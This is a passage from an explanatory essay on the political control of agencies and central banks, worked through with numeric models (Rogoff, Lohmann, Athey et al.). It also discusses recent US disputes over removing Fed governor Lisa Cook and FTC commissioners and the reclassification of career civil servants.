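L(w) = (1 + w²) × [k² + V/(1 + w)²],

and a small increase in w changes it at the rate 2wk² − 2V(1 − w)/(1 + w)³. At w = 0 this is −2V, so a banker who cares a little about output is better than one who cares only about inflation. At w = 1 it is 2k², so a banker slightly stricter than society is better than one who shares its preferences. The best w lies in between, where

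wk² = V(1 − w)/(1 + w)³.

With k = 1 and V = 3.375, the best w is 0.5, since (1.5)³ is 3.375 and both sides equal 0.5.

| Banker's weight on output, w | Average inflation | Variance of output | Society's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.38 | 4.375 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.16 | 3.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 3.125 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.10 | 3.28 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 3.69 |

The best central banker is stricter when the economy is calmer. The best w would be about 0.25 if V were 0.65 and about 0.75 if V were 16.

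In Rogoff's result, the banker's preferences are intermediate but the degree of political control is not, because the banker in every row of the table has full autonomy. A government that set policy itself would behave like the banker with w = 1 and produce a loss of 3.69. Full autonomy therefore gives a lower loss than full political control if the government picks the right banker, and the model offers no reason to choose a setting between them. The result is also an exception to the ally principle, since society does better with a banker whose preferences differ from its own.

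Better remedies may exist. If the government could commit to zero average inflation and still respond to shocks as society wishes, the loss would be 1 + V/2, or 2.69. Svensson's *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* shows that a bank with society's own weights can achieve this if its inflation target is below the rate society wants by the amount of the expected overshoot. In the example the target would be −1, and actual inflation would average zero. This works only if shocks to output or unemployment don't persist into later periods. Herrendorf and Lockwood, in *Rogoff's 'Conservative' Central Banker Restored*, defend the strict banker for a different reason. If wage-setters learn something about a shock before they sign contracts, the overshoot varies with circumstances. A strict banker can then be worth appointing even if the government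 also sets a target.

### Overruling the bank at a cost

Rogoff's banker needs protection from the government that appointed them. Suppose w is 0.5 and a shock would lower output by 3. The banker allows inflation of 1.5, and output falls 2 below normal. Because wages are already fixed, society would prefer inflation of 2.25 and a smaller fall in output. A government that shares society's preferences will be tempted to take over monetary policy.

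In Susanne Lohmann's 1992 model, the government can overrule the central banker, but doing so adds to its losses, so the degree of political control is also intermediate. Suppose that there is no shock in five years out of six, and that in the sixth a shock raises or lowers output by 4.5, with equal probability. The variance is still 3.375. The banker cares only about inflation, and overruling the banker adds 0.6 to the government's losses.

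In an ordinary year the government would like inflation of about 0.55, but the banker keeps it at zero. Overruling the banker would reduce the government's loss by slightly less than 0.6, so the government does not do it. After a shock that lowers output by 4.5, the government wants inflation of 2.80 and would overrule a banker who kept it at zero. The banker therefore allows 2.25, which is just enough that overruling is not worthwhile. The government never needs to overrule the banker, and people expect inflation of only 0.09 on average.

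| Cost of overruling | Average inflation | Society's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.69 |
| 0.3 | 0.35 | 2.90 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 2.88 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 3.11 |
| Prohibitive | 0 | 4.375 |

The optimal cost is intermediate, and society does better with it than with full political control, full autonomy, or Rogoff's best banker, under whom the loss is 3.125.

In Stephenson's setting, a fixed cost of overruling harmed voters because it stopped small changes and allowed large ones, and the presidents who wanted the largest changes had views furthest from voters'. In Lohmann's setting, the government shares society's aims, so it wants large changes only after large shocks, when society needs them too. But before an election, a government might want output 3 above normal even in an ordinary year. If it caught people by surprise, the same threat of overruling would lead a banker who wanted no inflation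 to allow inflation of 1.

The government must also be able to choose the banker's preferences and the cost of overruling quite precisely, which is hard to imagine in practice. Still, some laws resemble the model. In Britain, the Treasury may instruct the Bank of England on monetary policy for a limited time in extreme economic circumstances, and New Zealand's government can override the central bank in a crisis.

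### A cap on inflation

A central bank can face time inconsistency even if it shares society's aims exactly. Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2004), in *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy*, study a bank of this kind that also knows something the public does not. Unemployment is

U + expected inflation − inflation,

where U is the natural rate, which is higher than society would like. The loss is unemployment² + (inflation − t)², where t is the inflation rate that would suit current conditions if unemployment didn't matter. Only the bank sees t. The tighter the limits on the bank, the less it can respond to t. With looser limits, it can more easily claim that conditions justify a stimulus.

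They prove that the best rule is a cap on inflation, or a single fixed rate when the temptation is severe. Suppose U is 0.375 and t is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1. A bank with full discretion produces average inflation of 0.375 and a loss of 0.448. A fixed inflation rate of zero gives a loss of 0.474. The best cap is 0.25, which gives average inflation of 0.125 and a loss of 0.375. Under that cap, the bank gets the rate it wants half the time.

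The worse the temptation, the more often the best cap binds. In this example, if q is the share of the time that it binds, then

q(1 + q) = 2U.

The cap binds 20% of the time if U is 0.12 and 80% of the time if U is 0.72. When U is 1 or more, the cap always binds and the bank has no discretion.

This rule closely resembles the best ceiling on a biased agency, but the bank's decision is repeated, so society could reward restraint this year with more freedom next year, or punish high inflation by withdrawing freedom. Athey and colleagues prove that such schemes do not help if t follows a well-behaved distribution, such as a uniform or bell-shaped one, although economists had expected them to make the best rule complicated. The bank and society want the same things, so a punishment that makes the bank's future worse also makes society's future worse. For some less regular distributions, the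 best rule depends on the bank's record.

All of this assumes the bank knows something useful. If it doesn't, society can write the best policy into a rule and should leave the bank no discretion, apart from escape clauses for rare events. Athey and colleagues use this to challenge people who think central banks in rich countries know little that others don't, yet favor giving them wide discretion. They also ask why legislatures set rules that limit environmental regulators' discretion but treat monetary policy so differently.

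### Whether independence lowers inflation

Early studies compared countries by how independent their central banks were in law. In 1993, Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers published a well-known comparison of 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988. Average inflation was about 3 percent in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent banks, and about 8 percent in Spain and New Zealand, which had the least independent. Independence was not associated with the level or variability of growth or unemployment. The lack of a link with variability doesn't fit Rogoff's model, in which a stricter banker makes output less stable. One explanation is that independent banks avoided this tradeoff, but 16 countries are too few to settle the question.

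Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti (1992) examined 72 countries from 1950 to 1989 and found that central banks' legal independence was associated with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones. In developing countries, frequent replacement of the governor was a better predictor of inflation. This suggests that laws there often failed to protect governors, although governors can also lose their jobs because of high inflation.

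The main objection to the claim that independence lowers inflation is that countries that dislike inflation may be the ones that choose independent banks. Adam Posen argued in 1993 that a strong financial sector opposed to inflation explains both low inflation and central bank independence. Germans remembered the hyperinflation of the 1920s and might have had low inflation under almost any arrangement. Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron (1997) found that independence explained little of the difference in inflation between countries after controlling for other characteristics, such as openness to trade.

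Later studies use larger samples and look at changes over time. Ana Carolina Garriga and Cesar Rodriguez (2020) studied 118 developing countries from 1980 to 2013 and found that greater legal independence was associated with lower inflation in these countries too. Many countries reformed their central banks in the 1990s, when inflation was falling almost everywhere, so the effect of reform is hard to separate from the wider trend. Carola Binder used country reports to record political pressure on central banks directly. On average, about 10 percent of central banks faced such pressure, which was associated with higher and more persistent inflation.

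In a more direct study from 2024, Thomas Drechsel drew on archives to count personal contacts between presidents and officials of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, from 1933 to 2016. A meeting need not involve pressure, so he used a documented case, Richard Nixon's campaign for looser monetary policy before the 1972 election. He estimates that half as much pressure as Nixon applied, kept up for six months, raises the price level by more than 8 percent without raising output. The theory of time inconsistency predicts this combination. But the estimate relies heavily on one episode, and inflation in the 1970s had other causes, including the oil shocks.

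### The dispute over the Federal Reserve

The president appoints the seven governors on the Federal Reserve's board, with the Senate's consent, to staggered 14-year terms, and the law allows the president to remove them only "for cause". No president had tried to remove a governor until August 2025, when Donald Trump, who had repeatedly demanded lower interest rates, announced that he was firing Lisa Cook. He accused her of making false statements in mortgage applications in 2021, before she joined the board. Cook denies fraud, her lawyers have described an inadvertent error, and prosecutors have not charged her.

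A federal district court kept Cook in office while she challenged the dismissal, and the government asked the Supreme Court to suspend that order. On 29 June 2026 the justices refused by five votes to four. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), Chief Justice Roberts wrote that Cook was entitled to notice of the charges and a chance to respond before any decision. The majority also held that courts can review a president's claim to have cause, and that the limit on removing governors is constitutional. On the same day, the Court struck down similar protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission.

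The majority did not fully define "cause". It rejected the government's reading as too lenient and Cook's as too strict, and set a "substantial threshold" that depends on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's work. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains that the Court left open whether the facts allow Trump to remove Cook. Justice Thomas, in dissent, thought the alleged fraud was cause enough. Justice Barrett objected that the constitutional question was outside the case and deserved fuller treatment.

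The ruling also set out how Trump could try again, and he has. In August 2026 the White House told Cook that the president was again considering firing her (CBS News, *Trump mounts new effort to oust Lisa Cook from Fed board*). In October he set up a "committee of inquiry" to hold a hearing and recommend whether there is cause. Its members are Kevin Hassett, his chief economic adviser, and two other officials he chose for their posts. Cook's lawyers called it "demonstrably biased" (Rugaber, 2026, *Lawyers for Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook say White House hearing set up*). In November she declined to appear, and the committee has reserved the right to hold her absence against her (ABC News, 2026, *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing*). The administration has scheduled the hearing for 14 December (Talking Points Memo, 2026, *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won't Attend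 'Unfair Hearing' in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance*). As of early December, Cook remains in office and no court has decided whether there is cause.

The administration has also pressured the Fed's leadership. The Justice Department tried to investigate Jerome Powell, then the chair, over his testimony to Congress about a building renovation. A judge threw out the subpoenas, and the department later dropped the case.

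In Lohmann's terms, the dispute is about the cost of overruling the bank. If any past misstep could justify removal, overruling the bank would be easy, and governors might give way without anyone being fired. The majority made the same argument, warning that a governor who knew a pretext was available would bear it in mind when voting. But removal for cause is a poor version of Lohmann's override, because the government in her model steps in after a large economic shock, while a president with a complaint about a governor's mortgage can act whatever the state of the economy.

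Appointing the Fed chair has not given Trump the policy he wants either. He chose Kevin Warsh to succeed Powell in 2026 and called for a rate cut, but the Fed under Warsh raised rates in September. Rugaber (2026), in *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook*, reports that Trump and some of his advisers blamed the wider rate-setting committee. Removing Cook would change one of the committee's 12 votes.

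Francesco Bianchi and colleagues measured how markets respond to this kind of pressure by studying Trump's tweets criticising the Fed during his first term. They used minute-by-minute prices of contracts that pay according to the Fed's interest rate. Each tweet lowered the rate that investors expected by about 0.003 percentage points, and together the tweets lowered it by about 0.1 percentage points. Investors apparently thought the pressure would have a small effect.

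The market reaction in the second term is harder to interpret. On 21 April 2025, as Trump publicly attacked Powell, the S&P 500 index of American shares fell 2.4 percent and the dollar weakened, but investors were also worried about new tariffs. The day after Trump announced Cook's dismissal, the index rose 0.4 percent. The Court released its two rulings on removal together, and Thomas Berry of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told Courthouse News that Roberts may have wanted to spare markets half an hour of uncertainty about the Fed.

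The ABA Journal reports that some economists fear artificially low interest rates would cause lasting inflation. The dispute has not yet tested this forecast, because the Fed raised rates despite the president's pressure for a cut.

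## The case for tighter political control and its use in the United States

Most of the models discussed so far give reasons to keep politicians at some distance from officials. People who want closer control argue that officials drift from what elected leaders chose, that industries capture them, that their policies outlast the majorities that supported them, and that they make it hard for voters to know whom to blame. In the United States, the Supreme Court struck down job protection at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, on the same day it upheld similar protection for Federal Reserve governors.

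### Drift and lasting policies

Suppose the House wants a policy of 0, the Senate wants 1 and the president wants 3. They pass a law that sets policy at 1 but leaves the agency free to change it. An agency that wants 5 can move policy to 3 and keep it there, because the president will veto any bill that takes it lower. In papers from 1987 and 1989, Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast argued that politicians who foresee this will write procedures into the law that steer the agency before it decides, rather than rely on punishing it afterwards.

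An American agency that wants to issue a rule must normally publish a draft, take comments and explain its final choice. This prevents it from surprising Congress and gives groups that stand to lose time to complain to their representatives. Procedures can also favour particular groups. Drug companies must prove that a new medicine is safe and effective before they sell it. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the government had to show that a chemical posed an unreasonable risk before restricting it, which helped the chemical industry whoever ran the agency.

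The evidence is mixed on whether procedures steer agencies as Congress intends. Congress meant a change in the fees that Medicare pays doctors to benefit primary care, but Steven Balla (1998) found that the comment process did not tilt the result toward primary care doctors.

The same example shows how a policy can survive a change of majority. If voters replace both chambers with members who want −2, the president can still protect a policy of 3. A president can protect an old statute in the same way, but the statute would have stayed at 1, whereas the agency moved policy to 3 and can keep developing it. *Delegation and Lobbying* summarises Craig Volden's work as suggesting that legislatures rarely take back discretion they have granted, so the regulatory state gradually grows.

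Both arguments compare the agency with the politicians who wrote the law, and those politicians may not have wanted what voters wanted. If the median voter's ideal policy were 2.5, the agency's move from 1 to 3 would cut the voter's squared loss from 2.25 to 0.25.

### Capture and the lobbied agency

George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit. A few firms each have a lot at stake in a rule while each consumer has very little, so only the firms organise. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee (2006) found that American agencies tended to change draft rules to suit business commenters but not other commenters.

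*Delegation and Lobbying* shows that a legislature should give a lobbied agency less discretion in some cases but not in others. In the model, a stricter rule gives a higher outcome. The industry wants an outcome of 0, while Congress wants C and the agency wants A, both above 0. A shock, equally likely to be anywhere from −R to R, adds to the effect of any rule, and only the agency and the industry see it. Congress sets a status quo and a limit, d, on how far the agency may depart from it.

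The agency then proposes a rule and the industry lobbies to weaken it. Lobbying effort e lowers the outcome by e and costs the industry αe². It also costs the agency βe, for example in hearings and lawsuits. The industry stops when a little more effort would cost as much as it gains, which happens when e equals the final outcome divided by α. A stricter outcome therefore brings more lobbying, and an agency that knows this aims below its own ideal point:

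outcome = A − β/(2α).

β/(2α) is the lobbying pressure. Suppose α and β are both 1 and the agency wants 1.5, so the pressure is 0.5 and the outcome is 1. To get there, the agency proposes a rule that would produce 2, and the industry's effort of 1 brings it down to 1. If β were 3 or more, the agency would propose no regulation at all and the industry would not need to lobby. The chapter treats this as the definition of capture, so an agency that nobody lobbies may be the most captured of all.

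If Congress cares only about policy, it puts the status quo at C, and the best limit is

d = R − |A − β/(2α) − C|.

This is the earlier rule, R − b, except that the bias, b, is now the gap that remains after lobbying. The table gives the best limit when Congress wants 1 and R is 2. With these values, a limit of 2 leaves the agency free to do what it wants.

| Lobbying pressure | Agency wants 0.5 | Agency wants 1 | Agency wants 1.5 |
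|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Lobbying reduces discretion if the agency is no stricter than Congress, because it moves the agency further from Congress's position. If the agency is stricter, moderate lobbying moves it closer to Congress, which can then give it more discretion. Congress therefore prefers a regulator slightly stricter than itself, which is another exception to the ally principle.

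The industry can also give money to Congress. Let w be the weight that Congress puts on policy, and 1 − w the weight it puts on contributions. The status quo then falls to wC. Writing X for the outcome after lobbying, the model's assumptions give

d = R − √[(X − wC)² + (1 − w)X²/α],

although the chapter prints one sign in this formula the other way round. With A = 1.5 and a pressure of 0.5, X is 1, which is exactly what Congress wants on policy grounds. At w = 1 the agency has all the room it needs. At w = 0.5 the status quo falls from 1 to 0.5 and the limit from 2 to 1.13, because the industry is paying Congress to restrain an agency that has not strayed. For voters who also want 1, the expected loss rises from zero to 0.22. A tight statute can therefore be a product of capture too.

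### Whom voters should blame

In *The Federalist*, Alexander Hamilton argued that dividing executive power tends to "conceal faults and destroy responsibility". Martin and Raffler (2021) model a similar idea in *Fault Lines*. In their model, a politician and a bureaucrat jointly determine policy, and voters judge the politician by the result. The less control the politician has, the worse elections are at separating good incumbents from bad ones.

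In a simple example, half of all politicians are good. When the politician is in charge, public services turn out well 80 percent of the time under a good politician and 40 percent under a bad one. When the bureaucrat is in charge, they turn out well 60 percent of the time whoever holds office. Voters reelect the incumbent if services turn out well and otherwise elect a newcomer.

| Bureaucratic influence λ | Chance that the politician is good, after good services | After bad services | Chance of a good politician next term |
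|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 25% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 58% | 38% | 55% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Martin and Raffler tested the idea with survey experiments on nearly 9,000 citizens and local officials in Uganda. Respondents held politicians more responsible when they thought politicians had more power relative to bureaucrats. When they thought bureaucrats were responsible, they were less likely to expect good or bad performance to affect the incumbent's vote share. The experiments covered only one country and measured expectations about votes rather than actual votes.

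EGAP's *Priority Theme Spotlight* describes a field experiment by Raffler that tested closer political control in 260 Ugandan local governments. Politicians who received training and financial information knew the rules better and monitored officials more, and services improved. But this happened only in local governments that were not aligned with the country's dominant party. Oversight may help little when politicians have partisan reasons not to find fault.

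Tighter political control doesn't always give voters more information. Slough, in *Bureaucratic Quality and Electoral Accountability*, argues that what voters can learn from public services depends on the quality of the officials who deliver them, which may explain why publicising results improves accountability only sometimes. *How Organizational Capacity Can Improve Electoral Accountability* models a politician who chooses both a policy and the agency that will carry it out, and finds that differences in capacity between agencies help voters control politicians. The example above assumes that politicians behave the same way whatever λ is, but Lodato and colleagues find that enough bureaucratic influence can stop good politicians from pandering, which may be worth more to voters than better selection.

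### The instruments of control

Politicians have several ways to tighten control, and they affect different things.

| Instrument | Main effect |
|---|---|
| Detailed statutes | Reduce discretion |
| Comment periods and White House review | Reduce insulation by revealing an agency's plans, but raise it if they slow every change |
| Appointment of agency heads | Changes the agency's ideal point, and so its bias |
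| Dismissal at will | Reduces insulation and bureaucratic influence |
| Job protection for career staff | Raises insulation and bureaucratic influence |
| Strict review by courts | Reduces discretion, but can also stop a new president from changing policy |

Some of these controls work against each other. The comment procedure prevents an agency from surprising Congress, but it also prevents a new president from quickly repealing the previous one's rules. Since 1981 the White House has reviewed major draft rules from most agencies, and in February 2025 Trump extended this review to independent commissions such as the FTC. This made the commissions less independent of the president but did not change the range of rules they may lawfully issue.

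### Firing the heads of agencies

By law, the FTC's five commissioners serve seven-year terms, and the president may remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 Trump fired the two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) that the limit on removal violates the separation of powers, overruling *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld it.

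Chief Justice Roberts's opinion relies on the unitary executive theory. Under this theory, the Constitution gives "the executive Power" to one president, who needs help to use it and so must be able to dismiss anyone who exercises it on the president's behalf. Roberts cites the First Congress, which in 1789 accepted that the president could remove department heads, and a 1926 case about a postmaster. He also makes a democratic argument, taken from James Madison, that officials should depend on the president and the president on the people. Slaughter proposed letting Congress protect officials from dismissal whenever that was reasonable. Roberts replied that this would let Congress put the Justice Department or the Environmental Protection Agency out of the president's reach.

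According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), Justice Sotomayor argued in dissent that the Constitution does not mention removal, the Convention did not debate it, and early writers disagreed about it. Congress has created independent agencies since 1887. Sotomayor also asked why the ruling's reasoning should exempt only the Federal Reserve. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), she warned that the ruling would upset agencies that Congress designed to make decisions based on nonpartisan expertise, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission.

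Roberts doubts that independence leads to expert government. Quoting an earlier opinion, he writes that it often produces only "increased subservience to congressional direction". If so, the choice is between influence by the president and influence by congressional committees, which may be more remote from voters.

The ruling reduces insulation and influence but doesn't change discretion. Under the formula for the best level of insulation, abolishing insulation helps voters only if the existing level is more than twice the best level. In the Justice Department example, the best level is 0.8, so abolition always hurts voters. If the two sides' errors were swapped, the best level would be 0.2, and abolition would help whenever insulation was above 0.4.

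Nobody has measured these errors for the FTC. A commission with members from both parties is probably closer to the median voter than most presidents are, which is a reason to give its members some protection from being fired. But presidents already had considerable influence over the FTC. A new president can choose the chair from among the members, and the previous chair, Lina Khan, resigned in early 2025. Trump would have had a Republican majority as soon as the Senate confirmed a replacement. Firing the Democrats gave him control sooner and removed the members with the most reason to publicise the majority's mistakes.

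Another difficulty is that Congress gave these commissions their powers on the understanding that presidents would not control them. Suppose a commission is 0.1 away from Congress in the uniform example, with a ceiling of 0.9, and Congress expects to lose 0.009. If the commission now follows a president who is 0.3 away, the expected loss under the same ceiling rises to 0.063. Lowering the ceiling to 0.7 would reduce the loss only to 0.054, and Congress may not be able to lower it. In a concurring opinion, Justice Gorsuch expected presidents to veto bills that shrink their agencies' powers, which would mean Congress needed a veto-proof majority.

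The Congressional Research Service lists other options, such as quorum rules and supermajority votes. If the FTC needed four votes out of five to act, a president who fired the minority-party members would leave it with too few votes to do so. This would restore some insulation from the president, but the commission would make decisions more slowly or not at all.

The Court did not settle how far the ruling reaches. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president can probably now fire members of dozens of commissions at will, but it is unclear whether the same applies to lower-ranking officers, administrative judges and civil servants. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the opinion's language was "exceptionally broad" and could give the president direct control over virtually all federal employees. The administration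 had already dismissed some career staff, citing Article II of the Constitution, which deals with the president. *In rare move, full appeals court agrees to hear case* (Wagner, 2026) reported in June that the full Federal Circuit would hear a challenge to such firings.

### Who interprets the law

Another argument is that Congress gives agencies too much discretion. Article I gives all legislative powers to Congress, and under the nondelegation doctrine Congress may not give them away. Supporters of the doctrine argue that broad delegation lets legislators take credit for popular goals while agencies take the blame for the burdens. Since 1928, however, the Supreme Court has required only that a law give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Court last struck down federal laws on this ground in 1935. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it upheld, 6–3, a system in which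 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets the charges that phone companies pay to support services in poor and rural areas.

Historians of the nondelegation doctrine disagree about its origins. Julian Davis Mortenson and Nicholas Bagley argue that early Congresses delegated broadly and saw no constitutional problem, while Ilan Wurman finds evidence from the founding period that Congress could not delegate some powers. The models don't settle what the Constitution means, but they show when a strict ban on delegation would help the legislature. In the uniform example, the legislature does better giving the agency no discretion than full discretion only if the agency's bias is above 0.29. A ceiling on discretion usually does better than either, so a doctrine that allows delegation within limits is easier to defend than one that forbids it.

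The Court has reduced discretion more by changing how judges read statutes. Under *Chevron*, a 1984 decision, judges had to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous law. The Court overruled it in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), a dispute over whether herring fishermen had to pay for observers on their boats. Roberts held that the Administrative Procedure Act requires judges to decide for themselves what a law means. Where a law expressly gives an agency discretion, judges should still respect that and make sure the agency stays within its limits. Justice Kagan dissented, arguing that filling gaps in regulatory laws often takes expertise and policy judgement, and that Congress would rather leave that work to agencies than to courts.

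Judicial deference had allowed an agency to change its interpretation of a law when the presidency changed hands. The FCC imposed strict "net neutrality" rules on broadband providers in 2015, repealed them in 2017 and reimposed them in 2024. In January 2025 a federal appeals court, relying on *Loper Bright*, held that the law did not permit the rules.

Whether voters do better under a court's single reading of a law or under deference to each administration's reading depends on how much the right policy changes. If voters' loss is the square of the distance between the policy and the one they want, and the right policy is constant, a court's reading that misses by 1 gives them a loss of 1. Successive administrations that read the law 2 to the left and 2 to the right of what voters want give them a loss of 4. But administrations can respond to changes in circumstances and a fixed reading cannot,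 so deference is better if the right policy has a variance above 3.

*Loper Bright* shifts power from agencies to federal judges, who have life tenure and are more insulated from politics than any commissioner. Elected politicians gain control only if judges follow what Congress enacted or Congress responds by writing clearer laws. Presidents lose some control, because their agencies have fewer readings of a statute to choose from.

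### Job protection for career officials

Below the agency heads, the main change is a new employment category called Schedule Policy/Career. On his first day back in office, Trump revived a 2020 order that would have removed job protection from career officials who influence policy. The Office of Personnel Management's *Improving Performance, Accountability and Responsiveness in the Civil Service* (2026), a rule published in February, allows agencies to move such officials into the new category. They remain career employees hired on merit, but agencies can dismiss them at will, and they cannot appeal.

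The government argues that a president cannot check how thousands of officials use the powers Congress has delegated, and so needs to be able to dismiss those who obstruct the agenda voters chose. Trump's order of 3 June 2026, *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service*, cites surveys in which barely two-fifths of federal supervisors believed they could remove someone for serious misconduct, and only a quarter for seriously poor performance. The Office of Personnel Management adds that strong job security is fairly recent, since officials had no right of appeal for about six decades after the Pendleton Act.

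The Partnership for Public Service's *What Schedule Policy/Career means for the federal workforce* accepts that the government manages performance badly but denies that weak presidential control is the cause. It calls Schedule Policy/Career a move toward a modern spoils system. About 94 percent of the 40,500 public comments on the draft rule opposed it. The new rule requires each agency to have a policy against improper dismissals but leaves enforcement largely to the agency itself.

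The legal dispute concerns an exemption that Congress wrote in 1978 for positions of a "policy-determining" or "policy-making" character. A 2024 rule under President Biden confined it to political appointees, and the new rule removes that restriction. Protect Democracy's *Amended Complaint* (2026) argues that the administration is stripping career staff of protections that Congress required. Bednar's *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career* (2026) adds that taking away tenure without notice and a hearing may violate the constitutional right to due process.

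The June order covers about 8,000 employees, far fewer than the 50,000 the government first estimated. Several employees can hold the same position, and Bednar counted more than 4,800 positions in 54 major agencies. The Office of Management and Budget, which has 518 staff, transferred 137 positions, while the Department of Agriculture, which has over 74,000, transferred 81. Most of the positions on the list are for senior managers, and many involve budgets, procurement or personnel, but the list also includes epidemiologists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Bednar suspects that the government began with the positions easiest to defend in court and will add others later.

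There are signs that reclassification is expanding. In August, Heckman (2026) reported in *State Department expands push to reclassify employees as at-will workers* that the department was looking for more positions to convert. Wagner (2026) reported in *Federal job listings provide clues for next set of Schedule P/C conversions* that agencies had begun advertising jobs in the new category. Litigation continues, and on 28 October Justice Connection (2026) announced in *OPM’s Schedule P/C Rule Would Undermine Federal Employees’ Constitutional Rights* that it had filed a brief against the rule.

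The change reduces what the models call insulation and influence at the level where most expertise lies. It helps voters if career officials' views are far from voters' own and presidents' views are not, or if managers use it to dismiss people who do little work. Voters also gain from clearer responsibility if Martin and Raffler are right. The change hurts voters if officials no longer find expertise worth acquiring. In the earlier example from Gailmard and Patty's model, officials learned their jobs only if their chance of staying was above 88 percent. If each new president replaced one in five senior officials, that chance would fall to 80 percent and none of them would learn. Dismissing only people who had never become experts would not discourage learning, so the reasons for dismissals matter more than their number.

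### Loyalty and competence

Which officials a president dismisses depends on what the president wants from them. In *Bureaucrats under Populism* (2021), Greg Sasso and Massimo Morelli model populist leaders whose preference for loyal officials over competent ones gives officials a reason to pretend to be loyal.

The uniform example shows why a leader might prefer loyalty. Suppose a leader has promised a policy of 0.5 whatever the circumstances and wants to be seen keeping the promise. An uninformed but obedient official will deliver 0.5, so the leader loses nothing and voters lose 0.083. With an unbiased expert who acts on the evidence, voters would lose nothing, but the leader's promise would be broken almost every time. If the leader can dismiss officials at will, the expert may also deliver 0.5 to keep the job. Voters then lose 0.083 even though the government still employs an expert.

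Loyal officials can also be good for voters. If the leader wants the right policy and makes no such promise, an obedient novice who sets policy at 0.5 serves them better than an unrestrained expert whose bias is above 0.29.

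## Evidence on autonomy and performance

Whether closer political control helps voters depends partly on how well officials work when they have less freedom. Researchers have studied whether officials finish more projects, pay lower prices or catch more polluters when their superiors give them more discretion.

### Fukuyama's curve

The best-known claim on this subject is Fukuyama's proposal, in *What Is Governance?* (2013), that the quality of government rises with bureaucratic autonomy up to a point and then falls. He offers no data for it. Fukuyama defines autonomy by the instructions, or mandates, that politicians give an agency. The fewer and more general its mandates, the more autonomy it has. A completely autonomous agency sets its own goals.

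Fukuyama gives examples of failure from both too little autonomy and too much. Politicians who fill every post with supporters, or bind officials with detailed rules, get slow and poor work. Imperial Germany before the First World War and Japan before the Second had excellent, highly autonomous armed forces, which took over foreign policy from the politicians. He thinks micromanagement is the greater danger in capable states, so performance there peaks closer to full autonomy. In the early twentieth century, for instance, the US Forest Service did well by pursuing aims that Congress had not spelled out.

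The level of autonomy at which an agency performs best depends on its capacity, meaning its resources and the professional quality of its staff. An agency full of incompetent or corrupt officials needs strict rules, while one full of well-trained professionals does better with few. Fukuyama uses this to explain why development agencies tell poor countries to limit discretion although rich countries may need more of it. He guesses that Nigeria and China give officials too much autonomy and the United States too little, and that China's best level is well above Nigeria's. India needs less autonomy in some agencies and more in others. The agency that auctions radio spectrum needs stricter rules, but Hyderabad's water authority needs fewer conflicting orders.

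A simple formula reproduces the argument. Let z be autonomy, from 0 to 1, and let c be capacity, also from 0 to 1. Suppose that

quality = cz − z²/2.

The first term is the benefit of letting officials use their judgement, which is larger when they are more capable. The second is the harm from losing control of them, which grows faster as autonomy increases. Quality is highest when autonomy (z) equals capability (c).

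| Autonomy z | Quality if capacity is 0.3 | Quality if capacity is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.045 | 0.195 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.8 | −0.08 | 0.32 |
| 1 | −0.20 | 0.30 |

Raising autonomy from 0.3 to 0.6 helps the capable agency and harms the weak one, so a study of one would not show how the other would respond. A study comparing the capable agency at 0.6 and at 1 would find no difference, even though the agency performs best at a level between the two.

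The level of autonomy at which governance peaks in Fukuyama's account also differs somewhat from the level that is best for voters. He defines governance as how well officials carry out what their principals want, whether or not the government is democratic, and he doesn't judge the principals' goals. An agency that efficiently carries out a policy most voters dislike can therefore score well.

### A test in Brazil

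Fukuyama later helped to test the curve in *Calibrating autonomy* (Bersch and Fukuyama 2025), which splits autonomy into independence and discretion. Independence is freedom from politicians and their appointees, and is close to insulation and influence in the models. Discretion is freedom from laws, rules and protocols. Bersch and Fukuyama expected quality to rise steadily with independence and to peak at a middle level of discretion.

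*Two Faces of Autonomy*, a summary from Stanford University's CDDRL, describes a study based on a 2018 survey of more than 3,200 Brazilian federal officials, about 60 percent of whom were political appointees. The study also used personnel records on some 326,000 officials in the 95 most important federal agencies to measure each agency's capacity. This measure combines resources, salaries, length of careers and the share of staff in expert posts.

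The answers fitted both expectations. Officials who saw their agency as more independent rated its work more highly, with no sign of a peak. Officials who reported either very little or a great deal of discretion gave lower ratings than those in between, and the drop at high discretion was clearest in agencies with low capacity. The survey is the nearest thing to a direct test of Fukuyama's curve, and it supports the curve for discretion but not for independence. Stephenson's model predicts a peak in insulation, which the survey did not find.

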